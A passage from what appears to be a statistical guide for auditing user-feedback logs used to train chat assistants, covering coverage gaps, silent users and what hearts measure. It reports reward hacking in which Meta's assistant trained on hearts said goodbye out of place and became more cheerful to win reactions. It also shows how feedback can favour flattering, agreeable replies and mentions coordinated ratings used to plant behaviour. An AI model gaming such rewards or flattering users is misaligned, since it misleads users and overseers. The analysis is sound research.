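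GitHub excludes all interaction data from users who opt out. That includes their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which GitHub lists among the interaction data it collects. Students and teachers who get Copilot Pro for free are also exempt, as heise online's *Only with opt-out* reports.

Companies may also use some chats that are usually excluded. OpenAI may use content from sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work, even when the person has opted out. Anthropic may train its safety team's models on chats flagged for review. Most companies exclude their business customers' chats, but Meta may use the messages and feedback that people send to businesses that use its AI to write replies.

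Companies often treat minors' data separately. At OpenAI, a parent may control whether a linked teenager's conversations go into training. Meta leaves out public data from the accounts of under-18s in the EU, but this rule covers posts and comments and does not address chats with the assistant.

Data-use terms also change, so the auditor should record which terms applied in each month of the log. Meta began training on Europeans' conversations with its AI only in spring 2025. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found no clear way to opt out at Google or Meta, but Google's current notice describes one. The same review reports that Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would switch to using chats for training unless users opt out. If acceptance rates jump in the month of such a change, the cause may be new people in the log rather than the assistant.

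Deletions are harder to count because they can happen at any time. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* reports that deleted Claude chats stay out of training, and Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reports the same of content deleted at Meta. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have already seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. Some conversations never reach the company in readable form. Emirates 24/7's *Meta introduces ‘Incognito Chat’ on WhatsApp for private AI conversations* reports that Meta says it cannot see those in WhatsApp's Incognito Chat.

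The missing chats probably differ in topic from the rest. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, asked 354 American adults who use chatbots for emotional or social support how various controls would affect their willingness to use them this way. The option to delete what they had disclosed had the largest positive effect, ahead of training opt-outs, which participants found hard to understand. If people act on this preference, they will delete chats about distress more often than other chats, and the log will under-represent the conversations in which a bad reply can do the most harm.

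### How large the error can be

Let $w$ be the share of intended conversations that the log doesn't cover, $\bar v_c$ the average target value of the covered ones and $\bar v_u$ that of the rest. The true average is $(1-w)\bar v_c+w\bar v_u$, so using the covered average in its place gives an error of

$$\bar v_c-\big[(1-w)\bar v_c+w\bar v_u\big]=w\,(\bar v_c-\bar v_u)$$

The bias is the share of cases not covered times the difference between covered and uncovered cases. In the invented month, the log misses 40% of conversations. If 70% of covered replies and 60% of uncovered replies are good, the true share is 66%, and the log's figure is 4 percentage points too high. With no information about the uncovered replies, the auditor knows only that the true share is between 42% and 82%.

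An auditor can also apply the formula to each exclusion rule separately. Suppose the log leaves out business conversations (22% of the total), which go 15 points worse than those in the log, and opted-out users' conversations (9%), which go 5 points better. Leaving out the business conversations adds 3.3 points to the bias, while leaving out the opted-out users' conversations subtracts only 0.45, so the auditor should spend most of the effort on business accounts.

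### When missing conversations change the ranking

If every reply to a prompt were overestimated by 4 points, the error would cancel in training. But coverage error differs from reply to reply when the people missing from the log would rank the replies differently.

In a hypothetical case, an assistant can answer the same question chattily or tersely, and the log covers only personal accounts, which make up 60% of intended use. On personal accounts, 75% of chatty replies and 65% of terse ones are good. On business accounts, which make up the other 40%, the figures are 50% and 75%. Chatty replies lead by 10 points in the log, but across all intended use only 65% of them are good, compared with 69% of terse replies. Training on the log would therefore push the assistant towards chatty replies even though terse ones are better overall.

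If business users ask questions that personal users never ask, the reward model has no examples of them and must extrapolate from personal chats. The company may still deploy the resulting assistant to everyone. GitHub says that training on individual developers' data will improve its models for all users, which assumes that what those developers accept is a good guide to what suits the businesses whose data it excludes.

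The reply can also affect whether a conversation enters the log. Under the feedback exceptions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a conversation that would otherwise stay out enters the log if the reply pleases or annoys the user enough that they rate it. Suppose opted-out users have 200,000 of a million conversations, and both they and participating users rate 1% of their conversations. The log then holds all 800,000 conversations from participating users, but only the 2,000 that opted-out users rated. Its apparent feedback rate is 10,000 in 802,000, or about 1.25%, which is a quarter too high. A label showing how each conversation entered the log would let the auditor analyse the two groups separately.

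Departures have a similar effect over a longer period. In another invented case, half of an assistant's users like flattery and half dislike it. The assistant flatters everyone, and each month a fifth of the remaining users who dislike it leave. After six months, if nobody new has joined, 79% of the remaining users like flattery. Even if they all rated the assistant honestly, most would prefer a style that half of the original users disliked.

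### Conversations that do not belong

A log can also include cases that don't belong, which survey researchers call overcoverage. The resulting bias in an average is those cases' share of the log times the difference between their average and that of the other cases. If a test script produces 5% of all ratings and always clicks thumbs-up, while real users do so 70% of the time, the script raises the log's thumbs-up rate by 1.5 percentage points.

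Sen and colleagues warn that researchers can mistake automated programs and organisations' accounts for individual people. Removing them is usually right when the assistant is meant for people, but an assistant sold through an API may have automated programs among its intended users. Duplicates need similar care, because two of three identical requests are errors if an app repeated them after a network fault, but all three belong in the log if different people asked the same question.

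Internal testers are easy to identify, and their data can be useful even if it isn't representative, so it is best kept separate rather than discarded. GitHub trained on interaction data from Microsoft employees before it used customer data, and it reports that acceptance rates rose in several languages as a result. Nie and colleagues at Meta kept internal and user traffic separate for their chat characters. Their user-traffic reward model strongly favoured the twelfth version, which failed, while the internal-traffic model scored the new replies higher in only 43.7% of comparisons. Merging the two logs would have hidden this disagreement, which was a warning sign.

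Very heavy users belong in the log, but the company has to decide how much they should count. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 300 selected "power users" in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, account for 125,495 of its 4.7 million conversations, or 2.6%, although they are only about one in 8,800 of its users. They should keep that weight if the company wants to measure the quality of the average conversation. To measure the average user's experience, it should weight each conversation in inverse proportion to the number its user had. The choice between counting messages and counting conversations also matters. OpenAI notes that a change in how it sampled messages for its usage data altered some of the reported shares.

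People can also coordinate their ratings to plant a behaviour in the trained model, so the auditor should check whether unusual bursts of feedback come from linked accounts. The auditor should run these checks early, because privacy protections can make them impossible later. Anthropic separates feedback from user IDs before using it, so any limit on ratings per person would have to be applied before that step.

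### How Meta chose conversations for its chat characters

Nie and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they selected conversations. They first filter traffic for safety and privacy, which includes removing conversations with high-risk identifiers. Next, they use a language model to turn each prompt into numbers that represent its meaning, and a clustering step to remove prompts whose numbers are very close. Finally, they adjust the mix so that at least 10% of the sample is first turns of a conversation and no character supplies more than 3% of conversations. They also match features such as language, purpose and conversation length, either to the original traffic or to their own targets.

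Matching to the original traffic restores a balance that the earlier steps may have upset, but it can't bring back what the filters removed. If the safety filter drops most Spanish chats about self-harm, restoring the share of Spanish will fill the gap with Spanish chats about other things.

Most of the other rules change the population that the sample represents. Removing near-duplicates stops a few common prompts from dominating, but it also removes real uses, such as most copies of a greeting that a thousand people typed. The cap on characters gives less popular characters more influence than their share of users would. Both may be good choices for training a versatile model. The team says the 10% rule is meant to improve first impressions and the cap to balance learning across characters. But an average taken from the selected sample no longer describes the product's users. For example,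 if a character has 12% of traffic (an invented figure) and the cap cuts it to 3% of the sample, estimating quality across all traffic requires a weight of 4 for each of its conversations and 0.91 for each of the others.

The team also favours prompts that the assistant understood and answered well, because they give clearer training signals. This rule makes coverage depend on how the assistant replied and can remove the cases where it failed.

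When the team tried to select difficult prompts by picking those with low average reward scores, it unintentionally got four times too many role-play and romantic conversations. Long conversations scored lower whatever the quality of the reply, because the reward model's scores weren't comparable across prompts. The team switched to prompts whose candidate replies received widely differing scores. This selection still deliberately departs from the traffic, but it concentrates training on cases where the choice of reply matters.

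Old conversations can also cause a coverage problem, because users talk differently to a new version. In a live test, training on prompts sent to the latest version led to 10.6% more use per active user than training on prompts sent to earlier versions.

### Finding out how the missing conversations differ

Account totals give the share not covered, $w$, for each plan, country and language. They provide little information about the difference in quality, the other part of the formula.

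Published usage studies are of limited help because their samples often have the same gaps as the log. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of use. Their sample was logged-in adults on consumer plans, as *What ChatGPT Users Want* explains, so it leaves out the business accounts where work is most likely. OpenAI's later usage data also excludes deleted conversations, self-reported minors and people who opted out of training.

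The log itself can provide better evidence, because it may still contain earlier conversations from people who later opted out. Opt-outs at OpenAI and GitHub apply to new data. The auditor can have judges compare these earlier conversations with those of people who stayed in, and make the same comparison for people who later left the product. These comparisons are imperfect because whatever made someone opt out or leave may also have changed their later conversations.

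The company needs a panel of people who agree to share their conversations to cover groups that never enter the log. *Bowling with ChatGPT* describes a panel of 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories and answered a survey about how they use chatbots. They could also donate their record of which replies they had rated. An auditor could build a similar panel from business users (with their employers' permission) and people who have opted out, then have judges score the replies both groups received against the target value.

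Panels also have coverage problems. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that the 237 users of the companion service Character.AI who donated their chats were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves than those who declined. The researchers corrected for this with a Heckman selection model, which first predicts who will donate and then uses the prediction to adjust the results. The correction relies on assumptions about the unmeasured reasons for donating, so it is safer to recruit a varied panel than to adjust the results afterwards.

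The panel also has to be large enough. With 300 covered and 300 uncovered conversations, each from a different person, the 10-point difference in the invented month would have a 95% margin of error of about 7.6 points. Multiplying both figures by the 40% of conversations not covered gives a bias of 4 points, plus or minus 3. The panel would need about four times as many people to test, with the same precision, whether the difference varies between two styles of reply.

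## Estimate the bias from users who leave no feedback

Most logged conversations contain no verdict from the user. At Meta, for example, only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. Nonresponse error arises when the quality of a reply affects whether the user reacts to it. A low response rate alone does not cause bias. If a company picked one reply in a thousand at random and every user gave an honest verdict, 10,000 verdicts would usually estimate the share of good replies to within one percentage point.

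To separate this bias from measurement error, we assume for now that users who react always give a thumbs-up to a good reply and a thumbs-down to a bad one.

### Meng's formula for the error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error in an average taken only from the cases that someone happened to record. Let $Y$ be 1 for a good reply and 0 for a bad one, and let $R$ be 1 if the reply received feedback and 0 if it did not. If a share $f$ of all replies received feedback, then

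$$\bar Y_{\text{with feedback}}-\bar Y_{\text{all}}=\rho_{R,Y}\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma_Y$$

Here $\rho_{R,Y}$ is the correlation between a reply receiving feedback and being good, and $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of $Y$. The average of $Y$ among replies with feedback is $\mathbb{E}[RY]/\mathbb{E}[R]$, and subtracting $\mathbb{E}[Y]$ leaves $\mathrm{Cov}(R,Y)/\mathbb{E}[R]$. Writing the covariance as the correlation times the two standard deviations, with $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$ for that of $R$, gives the formula. It holds however people decide whether to respond but, as Meng points out, only if the recorded answers can be trusted.

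Suppose 70% of replies are good, users react to 0.1% of them, and the correlation is −0.01. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}=0.458$, so the error is

$$-0.01\times\sqrt{999}\times0.458=-0.145$$

The thumbs-up share would be about 55.5% instead of 70%, more than 14 points too low. Even a correlation of −0.01 means here that users react to 0.148% of bad replies and 0.079% of good ones, or nearly twice as often to the bad ones. The correlation has to be small when so few replies get any reaction. With these figures, Meng's limits for the correlation between two yes-or-no variables are −0.048 and +0.021.

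The formula also shows how much the clicks are worth. A simple random sample with the same mean squared error would have a size of roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho_{R,Y}^2}=\frac{1}{999}\times\frac{1}{0.0001}\approx10$$

The clicks therefore give about as much information as ten randomly sampled judgements, however large the log is. A confidence interval based on the number of clicks would hide this. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) describes the same problem in large opinion surveys, whose error bars show only the sampling error when they should show the total error.

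Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. Using a large survey of voters, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between planning to vote for Donald Trump and having one's answer recorded, so Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to appear in the data. With that correlation, reports from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400.

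An auditor shouldn't carry a correlation over from one product to another, because it depends on the response rate. If a bigger button made users ten times as likely to react to good and bad replies alike, the correlation in the example would go from −0.01 to −0.032 and the thumbs-up share would stay at 55.5%. Ratios of response propensities are easier to work with. If $p$ is the true share of good replies, $s$ the share of clicks that are thumbs-up, and $r_+$ and $r_-$ the average response propensities of good and bad replies, then

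$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{r_+}{r_-}$$

Collecting more clicks therefore reduces the bias only if it brings the two propensities closer together.

### Truthful clicks can reverse a ranking

The invented response rates below would produce the scores in the earlier example of frank and agreeable replies to users with a flawed plan.

| | Agreeable replies | Frank replies |
|---|---|---|
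| Share that are good | 60% | 70% |
| Good replies that get a thumbs-up | 4% | 2% |
| Bad replies that get a thumbs-down | 2% | 4% |
| Thumbs-up per 1,000 replies | 24 | 14 |
| Thumbs-down per 1,000 replies | 8 | 12 |
| Thumbs-up as a share of clicks | 75% | 54% |

Frank replies are better but score 21 points lower in the log, so training on those scores would favour the agreeable replies. Checking each click would not reveal this bias, because every click in the table is correct.

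The ranking reverses because the ratio $r_+/r_-$ is 2 for agreeable replies and 0.5 for frank ones. If users were five times as likely to react to a bad reply as to a good one for both types, the scores would fall to 23% for agreeable replies and 32% for frank ones, and frank replies would still lead. The true odds of being good are 1.5 for agreeable replies and 2.33 for frank ones, so the ranking reverses when the ratio for agreeable replies is more than 1.56 times the ratio for frank ones. In the table, it is four times as high.

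A log that contains only positive reactions is more easily biased than one with both thumbs up and thumbs down. If the company counts hearts and labels everything else 0, a type's score is $p\times r_+$, which in the example is 2.4% for agreeable replies and 1.4% for frank ones. The order reverses once users react to good agreeable replies more than 1.17 times as readily as to good frank ones. A style that makes people more willing to click on anything raises the score when only hearts are counted, whereas with both thumbs it raises both counts and the effect cancels out.

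Hearts seem to depend on more than quality. Han and colleagues found that they are more common in certain kinds of conversation, such as personal writing and bonding with the AI, and that users often leave one to end a conversation on a happy note. Users also rarely react positively to a refusal, even an appropriate one, so the heart model sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped.

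### Who clicks, and how often

Few companies publish response rates. *From Metrics to Meaning*, an Amazon paper, reports that users give feedback on fewer than 5% of responses from the company's production chatbot. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026), a Cisco study, puts the rate in production systems at 0.5% to 5% and reports that the topic with the most feedback typically has 10 to 30 times the response rate of the topic with the least.

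Self-reported feedback rates are much higher. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, and 76% said they had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at some point. Of the 400 who answered a question about frequency, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. These figures are not comparable with the rates above, because a session can contain many replies and a single click would count. Cooper and Zafiroglu were also looking for people who had given feedback, and they warn that their sample does not represent ChatGPT users in general.

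The survey is more useful for showing who might be missing. Daily users were more likely than others to have clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, though the association was weak. Among the 78 respondents who had not used any of ChatGPT's feedback features, the most common reason, given by 35%, was not knowing the option existed. The silence of users who don't know about the feature probably has little to do with the quality of any one reply, but it can still bias the feedback if they want different things from the assistant than daily users do.

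There is little evidence on whether satisfied or dissatisfied users click more. Morandi and Viswanathan say that people react far more often when something breaks, and mention industry surveys in which there is 1.5 to 6 times as much negative feedback as positive. But these ratios also depend on how many replies were good. If there are two thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, users react to bad replies twice as often as to good ones when half of all replies are good, and 18 times as often when 90% are. In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues assume instead that people give feedback on replies they feel strongly about, which could raise the response rate for both very good and very bad replies.

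To estimate this bias, someone other than the user would have to judge a sample of replies, so that the rate of user feedback on good replies could be compared with the rate on bad ones. None of these works reports that comparison for a real product. The bias may also vary between products, since dissatisfied users can't give negative feedback if the only button is a heart.

### Why the clicks alone cannot give the answer

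The Cisco study opens with a deployment in which only 34% of the feedback was positive, while the estimated true quality was 83%. The figures come from an earlier filing, Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, which shares an author with the study. An invented log with the same share of positive feedback can show whether clicks could support such a correction. Of its 100,000 replies, 340 got a thumbs-up and 660 got a thumbs-down. Each of the following explains these counts exactly.

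| True share of good replies | Good replies that get a thumbs-up | Bad replies that get a thumbs-down | Ratio of bad to good response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1 |
| 60% | 0.57% | 1.65% | 2.9 |
| 83% | 0.41% | 3.88% | 9.5 |

The log contains only the counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but the auditor needs three numbers: the share of good replies and the two response rates. Two counts aren't enough to determine three unknowns, and a bigger log only makes the counts more precise. Splitting the log by topic doesn't help either, because each topic adds two counts and three unknowns.

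Estimating what silent users thought requires some knowledge from outside the logs. The most common assumption is that, within a topic, the quality of a reply doesn't affect whether users rate it. The auditor can then weight each rating by the inverse of its topic's response rate, a method called inverse probability weighting. Suppose two topics have equal traffic. In the first, 80% of replies are good and users rate 0.5% of all replies. In the second, 40% are good and users rate 5%. The raw thumbs-up share is 44%, but weighting the ratings by 200 and 20 respectively gives 60%, the true share of good replies.

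The same method fails for the frank and agreeable replies. Their overall response rates are 2.6% and 3.2%, so all clicks on frank replies get one weight and all clicks on agreeable replies get another. This leaves the thumbs-up shares within each type at 54% and 75%. To recover the true shares of 70% and 60%, the auditor would have to weight a click by 25 where the response rate is 4% and by 50 where it is 2%. Calculating those weights would require knowing separately how often users react to good replies and to bad ones.

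### The Cisco simulations

Morandi and Viswanathan tested several corrections on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with four AI replies each and a GPT-4 score for every reply. They counted the 62.5% of replies that scored 7 or more out of 10 as good. They then hid the scores and simulated clicks, all of them truthful. They used software to sort the prompts by meaning into 18 topics, each with its own response rates. Simulated users reacted to between 2% and 12% of good replies and up to ten times as often to bad ones.

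The raw share of positive feedback was 26%, which was 36 points too low. Weighting by topic still left it 25 points too low, because dissatisfied users clicked more within each topic as well. Five Bayesian models combined the counts with prior assumptions about the unknown rates. The four without specific information about how users respond were off by 22 to 33 points, and one of these overshot to 85%.

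The fifth model added the assumptions that users react to about 7% of good replies and about 2.5 times as often to bad ones, with wide margins around both figures. Its estimate of the share of good replies was 55%, less than 8 points too low, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. Across 50 simulated sets of clicks, its interval contained the true share every time. The model that assumed equal response rates within each topic gave intervals only about 6 points wide, and none of them contained the true share.

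The researchers then varied the maximum ratio between the response rates for bad and good replies. The errors below are in percentage points.

| Maximum ratio | Raw positive share | Weighted by topic | With prior knowledge of response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

With prior knowledge, the error stayed between 4 and 13 points throughout. But when satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond (the first row), the correction made a nearly accurate figure much worse. An auditor who is unsure which row matches the product cannot assume that correcting the figure is safer than leaving it uncorrected.

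The test was also easier than using a real log would be. The prior for good replies was centred on 7%, exactly the middle of the range from which the simulator drew the rates. About 17% of replies received feedback, several times the published rates. The sorting software could not place nearly half of the replies in a topic, so the researchers dropped them. A company that dropped such replies would add coverage error to its estimate.

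For a new product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors from the feedback counts, on the assumption that about half of all replies are good. In the invented log, 0.34% of replies get a thumbs-up, so their method would centre the response rate for good replies on twice that, 0.68%. But using this rate to estimate the share of good replies just returns the assumption, because if 0.34% of all replies are good and get a thumbs-up, and 0.68% of good replies get one, then half of all replies must be good. The wide margins let the estimate move away from 50%, but the log as a whole contains no evidence about whether it should be higher or lower.

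The researchers argue that the shortcut is harmless because a true quality anywhere between 30% and 70% would give response rates within the margins, and they call this range wider than is reasonable for a commercial product. But the 83% in their opening example lies outside it. For that figure to be right, users would have to have reacted to bad replies 9.5 times as often as to good ones. The filing's core method also assumes equal response rates within each topic, and its intervals missed the truth in all 50 simulations. The study reports no check of the 83% against human judgements, so the case is much better evidence of how large a correction a model can produce than of how wrong the feedback was.

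An auditor also can't choose the right model by checking which fits the clicks best. The model with prior knowledge and the one that assumed equal response rates predicted held-out feedback counts almost equally well, although their errors were 8 and 26 points respectively. The researchers recommend varying the priors within plausible limits. If the estimate changes a lot, the data are too weak to determine the bias, and the auditor needs a random sample of cases that someone has judged carefully.

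### When silence is not a negative

A log of thumbs at least contains some definite complaints. A log of copied replies, like a log of hearts, contains none. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method for such logs called ImplicitRM. It treats an observed copy as the product of two hidden yes-or-no variables, whether the user liked the reply (preference) and whether the user was going to act on that opinion (action):

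$$\text{copy}=\text{preference}\times\text{action}$$

This gives four groups, of which only one produces a copy.

| Group | Preference | Action | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | Copy |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | No copy |
| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | No copy |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | No copy |

ImplicitRM trains two estimators on top of a language model. One predicts the probability $q$ that the user likes the reply, and the other predicts the probability $t$ that the user acts. If the reply was not copied, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

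$$\frac{q(1-t)}{1-qt}$$

As an invented example, suppose $q$ is 0.7. In casual conversation, where people rarely copy anything and $t$ might be 0.2, an uncopied reply still has a 65% chance of having pleased the user. In a question-and-answer tool where $t$ is 0.9, the chance is only 19%, so the lack of a copy is stronger evidence that the reply didn't please the user. Training alternates between two steps. The software first estimates the probability that each reply belongs to each group, then updates both estimators as though those probabilities were correct. An uncopied reply might therefore be treated in training as 65% positive instead of negative.

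By the paper's theorem, the resulting training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. Unbiased means that, on average, the objective equals the one a developer would use if every user's preference were known. The derivation also assumes that preference and action are independent given the prompt and reply. This assumption would fail if, say, people who dislike a reply were less inclined to act at all.

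The first condition is the hard one to meet, for the same reason as with the thumbs. A reply is copied with probability $q\times t$, and we can estimate only this product from the log. A reply with $q=0.7$ and $t=0.2$ is copied 14% of the time, and so is one with $q=0.2$ and $t=0.7$. The two estimators enter the objective symmetrically, so swapping them would fit the copies just as well. We therefore need information other than the copies to tell which estimator represents preference, and the theorem does not specify what that information is.

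Wang and colleagues made simulated copies of three public datasets with known ratings. They then tested how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model explained.

| Dataset | Silence treated as negative | Best of the other methods | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 12% | 28% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 48% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 75% | 79% |

Most of the gain comes from no longer treating silence as negative feedback, and several older methods also avoid doing that. ImplicitRM improves on the best of them by three or four points, though another method had a smaller average absolute error on two of the datasets. The researchers also used the reward models to train assistants to refuse harmful requests. An AI judge then rated the assistants' replies to a set of adversarial requests. For one assistant, it rated 93% of replies safe after training with ImplicitRM,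 91% with the best alternative they tried, and 84% with a reward model that treated silence as negative.

The simulation left out the most dangerous kind of nonresponse, in which users react to good replies of one type more often than to good replies of another. The researchers hid the feedback on some good replies at random, so every good reply had the same chance of showing a copy. (They also made users less likely to act on bad replies, but a bad reply produces no copy either way.) With equal chances, a better type of reply still collects more copies, so even a crude count ranks the types correctly. The agreeable replies overtook the frank ones only because users reacted to good agreeable replies twice as often, and the simulation didn't include such a difference. It also never set the chance that a good reply shows a copy below 10%, so it provides little evidence about reactions as rare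 as hearts.

The method treats every copy as a sign that the user liked the reply. The researchers list this as a limitation because people sometimes click the copy button by mistake.

### Bounds, and questions to silent users

An auditor who distrusts all these assumptions can start with bounds. The invented log has 340 thumbs-up and 660 thumbs-down on 100,000 replies. The silent users might all have disliked their replies or all have liked them, so the true share of good replies lies between 0.3% and 99.3%. That range is too wide to be useful, but the clicks alone can't narrow it. If the auditor assumes that users react to bad replies between one and four times as often as to good ones, the range narrows to between 34% and 67%.

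Bounds are more useful for rankings. In the log, agreeable replies score 75% and frank ones 54%, or odds of 3 and 1.17. Frank replies could be at least as good in truth only if $r_+/r_-$ were at least 2.6 times as high for agreeable replies as for frank ones. If the auditor finds a difference of that size believable, the log doesn't show which type is better. This calculation needs no prior for the quality of the product, and it focuses the argument on the one quantity that could change what the assistant learns.

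A company can replace assumptions with data by picking replies at random and putting a short question under each, such as "Did this answer your question?" Users then no longer decide which replies they are asked to rate, and nobody stays silent because they didn't notice the thumb button. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that by May 2024 ChatGPT might ask a user to choose between two replies. If a company chose at random when to ask this, it would get a random sample of requests, with a comparison of two replies to each prompt.

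People can still ignore the question. If 30% answer and 80% of them approve, the true share could be anywhere between 24% and 94%. The company can learn more by varying the request at random. Suppose a plain question gets answers from 20% of users, 80% of them positive, and the same question with a small payment gets answers from 50%, 74% of them positive. If everyone who would answer the plain question would also answer the paid one, and the payment doesn't change anyone's verdict, then the 30% whom the payment brought in were positive only

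$$\frac{0.50\times0.74-0.20\times0.80}{0.30}=70\%$$

of the time. The reluctant users are less satisfied than the eager ones, so the half who never answered may be less satisfied still. If they resemble the reluctant group, the overall share is 72%.

The company can also follow up with silent users. It keeps the clicks it has, draws a random sample of replies that got no reaction, and pursues those users with a personal message or a larger payment. In the example log, 99,000 replies got no reaction. If 500 users from that group all answer and 70% approve, the overall estimate is $0.01\times34\%+0.99\times70\%$, or about 70%, with a margin of error of 4 points. The thousand original clicks hardly affect it. If only half of the 500 answer and 70% of those approve, the approval rate among silent users could again be anything from 35% to 85%. It is therefore better to pursue 200 people until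 nearly all of them reply than to send 5,000 messages that most people ignore.

Users have to be asked for feedback at a time that suits the target value. Comparing immediate answers with answers given a week later would mix nonresponse error with a change in what the question measures.

The table compares the methods on the example log, assuming that 70% of its replies are in fact good.

| Method | Result | What it depends on |
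|---|---|---|
| Bounds without assumptions | 0.3% to 99.3% | Truthful clicks |
| Bounds on response rates | 34% to 67% | Bad replies drawing one to four times as many reactions as good ones |
| Modelled propensities | 56% | Bad replies drawing 2.5 times as many |
| Random requests, 30% answered, 80% of answers positive | 24% to 94% | Honest answers |
| Follow-up of 500 silent users, all answering | 70%, plus or minus 4 points | Honest answers, and reaching everyone in the sample |

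The bounds on response rates miss the true value here because the real ratio is about 4.5, just outside the assumed limit. A modelled propensity costs the least and can cover every reply in the log, but its precision comes largely from the assumed ratio. Follow-up is expensive per case, but a few hundred cases can test a ratio that the company then applies to millions of clicks.

That test has to be done separately for each kind of reply that training might favour. An overall ratio of 4.5 could combine a ratio of 2 for agreeable replies with a ratio of 8 for frank ones, and applying 4.5 to both would leave the ranking distorted. With 500 silent users for each type, a 10-point difference in quality has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is small enough to show that frank replies are better but too large to measure the difference precisely.

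## Test what thumbs-up clicks and heart reactions measure

A heart can mean that the user thought the reply was good, but it can also mean thanks, goodbye, relief, or pleasure that the assistant took the user's side. Suppose a user asks whether a mole looks dangerous, reads that it is probably harmless, and leaves a heart. The user would have done the same if the reassurance had been false, because they were relieved and had no way to check the answer. The log records all these meanings identically. This measurement error affects training when a worse reply to the same prompt would get more clicks.

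### What Meta's assistant learned from hearts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta's assistant, changing only the weight of the heart reward. The weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) stayed the same. They then randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
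| Hearts per message, relative to weight 0 | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The paper reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score comes from a Bradley–Terry reward model, which has no natural zero. The differences in score are more informative. If the gap were the same on every prompt, a drop of 0.25 points would correspond to a predicted chance of about 56% that the original version's reply is preferred, and a drop of 0.07 points to about 52%.

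The gain in hearts is also less certain than it looks. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 1% to 19% for the smaller gain and from 19% to 37% for the larger. Han and colleagues randomised users, who can each send many prompts, but calculated the intervals as if every prompt were independent. Correct intervals would probably be wider, and the smaller gain may be due to chance.

Replies changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Their length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

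They also said goodbye more often, sometimes when it made no sense. In one example, a user greets the assistant, and the high-scoring reply says that it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. The version with the most weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. This is reward hacking, because the farewells raised the score without improving the replies.

Goodbyes account for little of the gain in hearts, however. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The heaviest weight added about 2,080 such messages per 100,000. Since the average message gets one heart per thousand, these would bring about 2 more hearts than the same number of average messages, but the total rose by 28. Filtering out goodbyes would therefore leave most of the change, which is harder to filter because a cheerful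 tone is not a fault in itself. Han and colleagues suggest using the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high, which should still allow a goodbye when the user is leaving.

The team relied on the separate safety reward to offset the heart model's penalty for appropriate refusals, but safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point. Part of the penalty may reflect how the assistant refuses. In the experiment *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explanations substantially raised people's satisfaction with refusals. Across all replies, though, people who saw explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied on average than people who saw no refusals. Training on such ratings would reward an assistant for explaining its refusals better, but also for refusing less often.

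People in that experiment were consistently more satisfied with genuine answers than with invented ones, so their ratings contained some information about truth. The heart model seems to have learned little of that information. Han and colleagues found it poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

### Why predicting hearts is not enough

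Han and colleagues nonetheless call hearts a solid proxy for user satisfaction. One of their two main reasons is that their reward model predicts hearts well. They took ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained directly on hearts, and calculated each version's average reward-model score on the same 10,000 prompts. The correlation between these scores and the changes in the rate of heart reactions in live tests was 0.95.

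This shows that a company can estimate, before releasing a new version, how many hearts it will get. It doesn't show that hearts measure satisfaction, because the correlation is between predicted and actual hearts. A pollster could likewise predict exactly how many people will claim to have voted without learning how many did. The correlation is also uncertain because it comes from only ten versions, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.80 to 0.99.

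The model also did well on single messages, scoring a message with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. But the two messages came from different conversations, so much of that accuracy could have come from recognising emotional topics and farewells.

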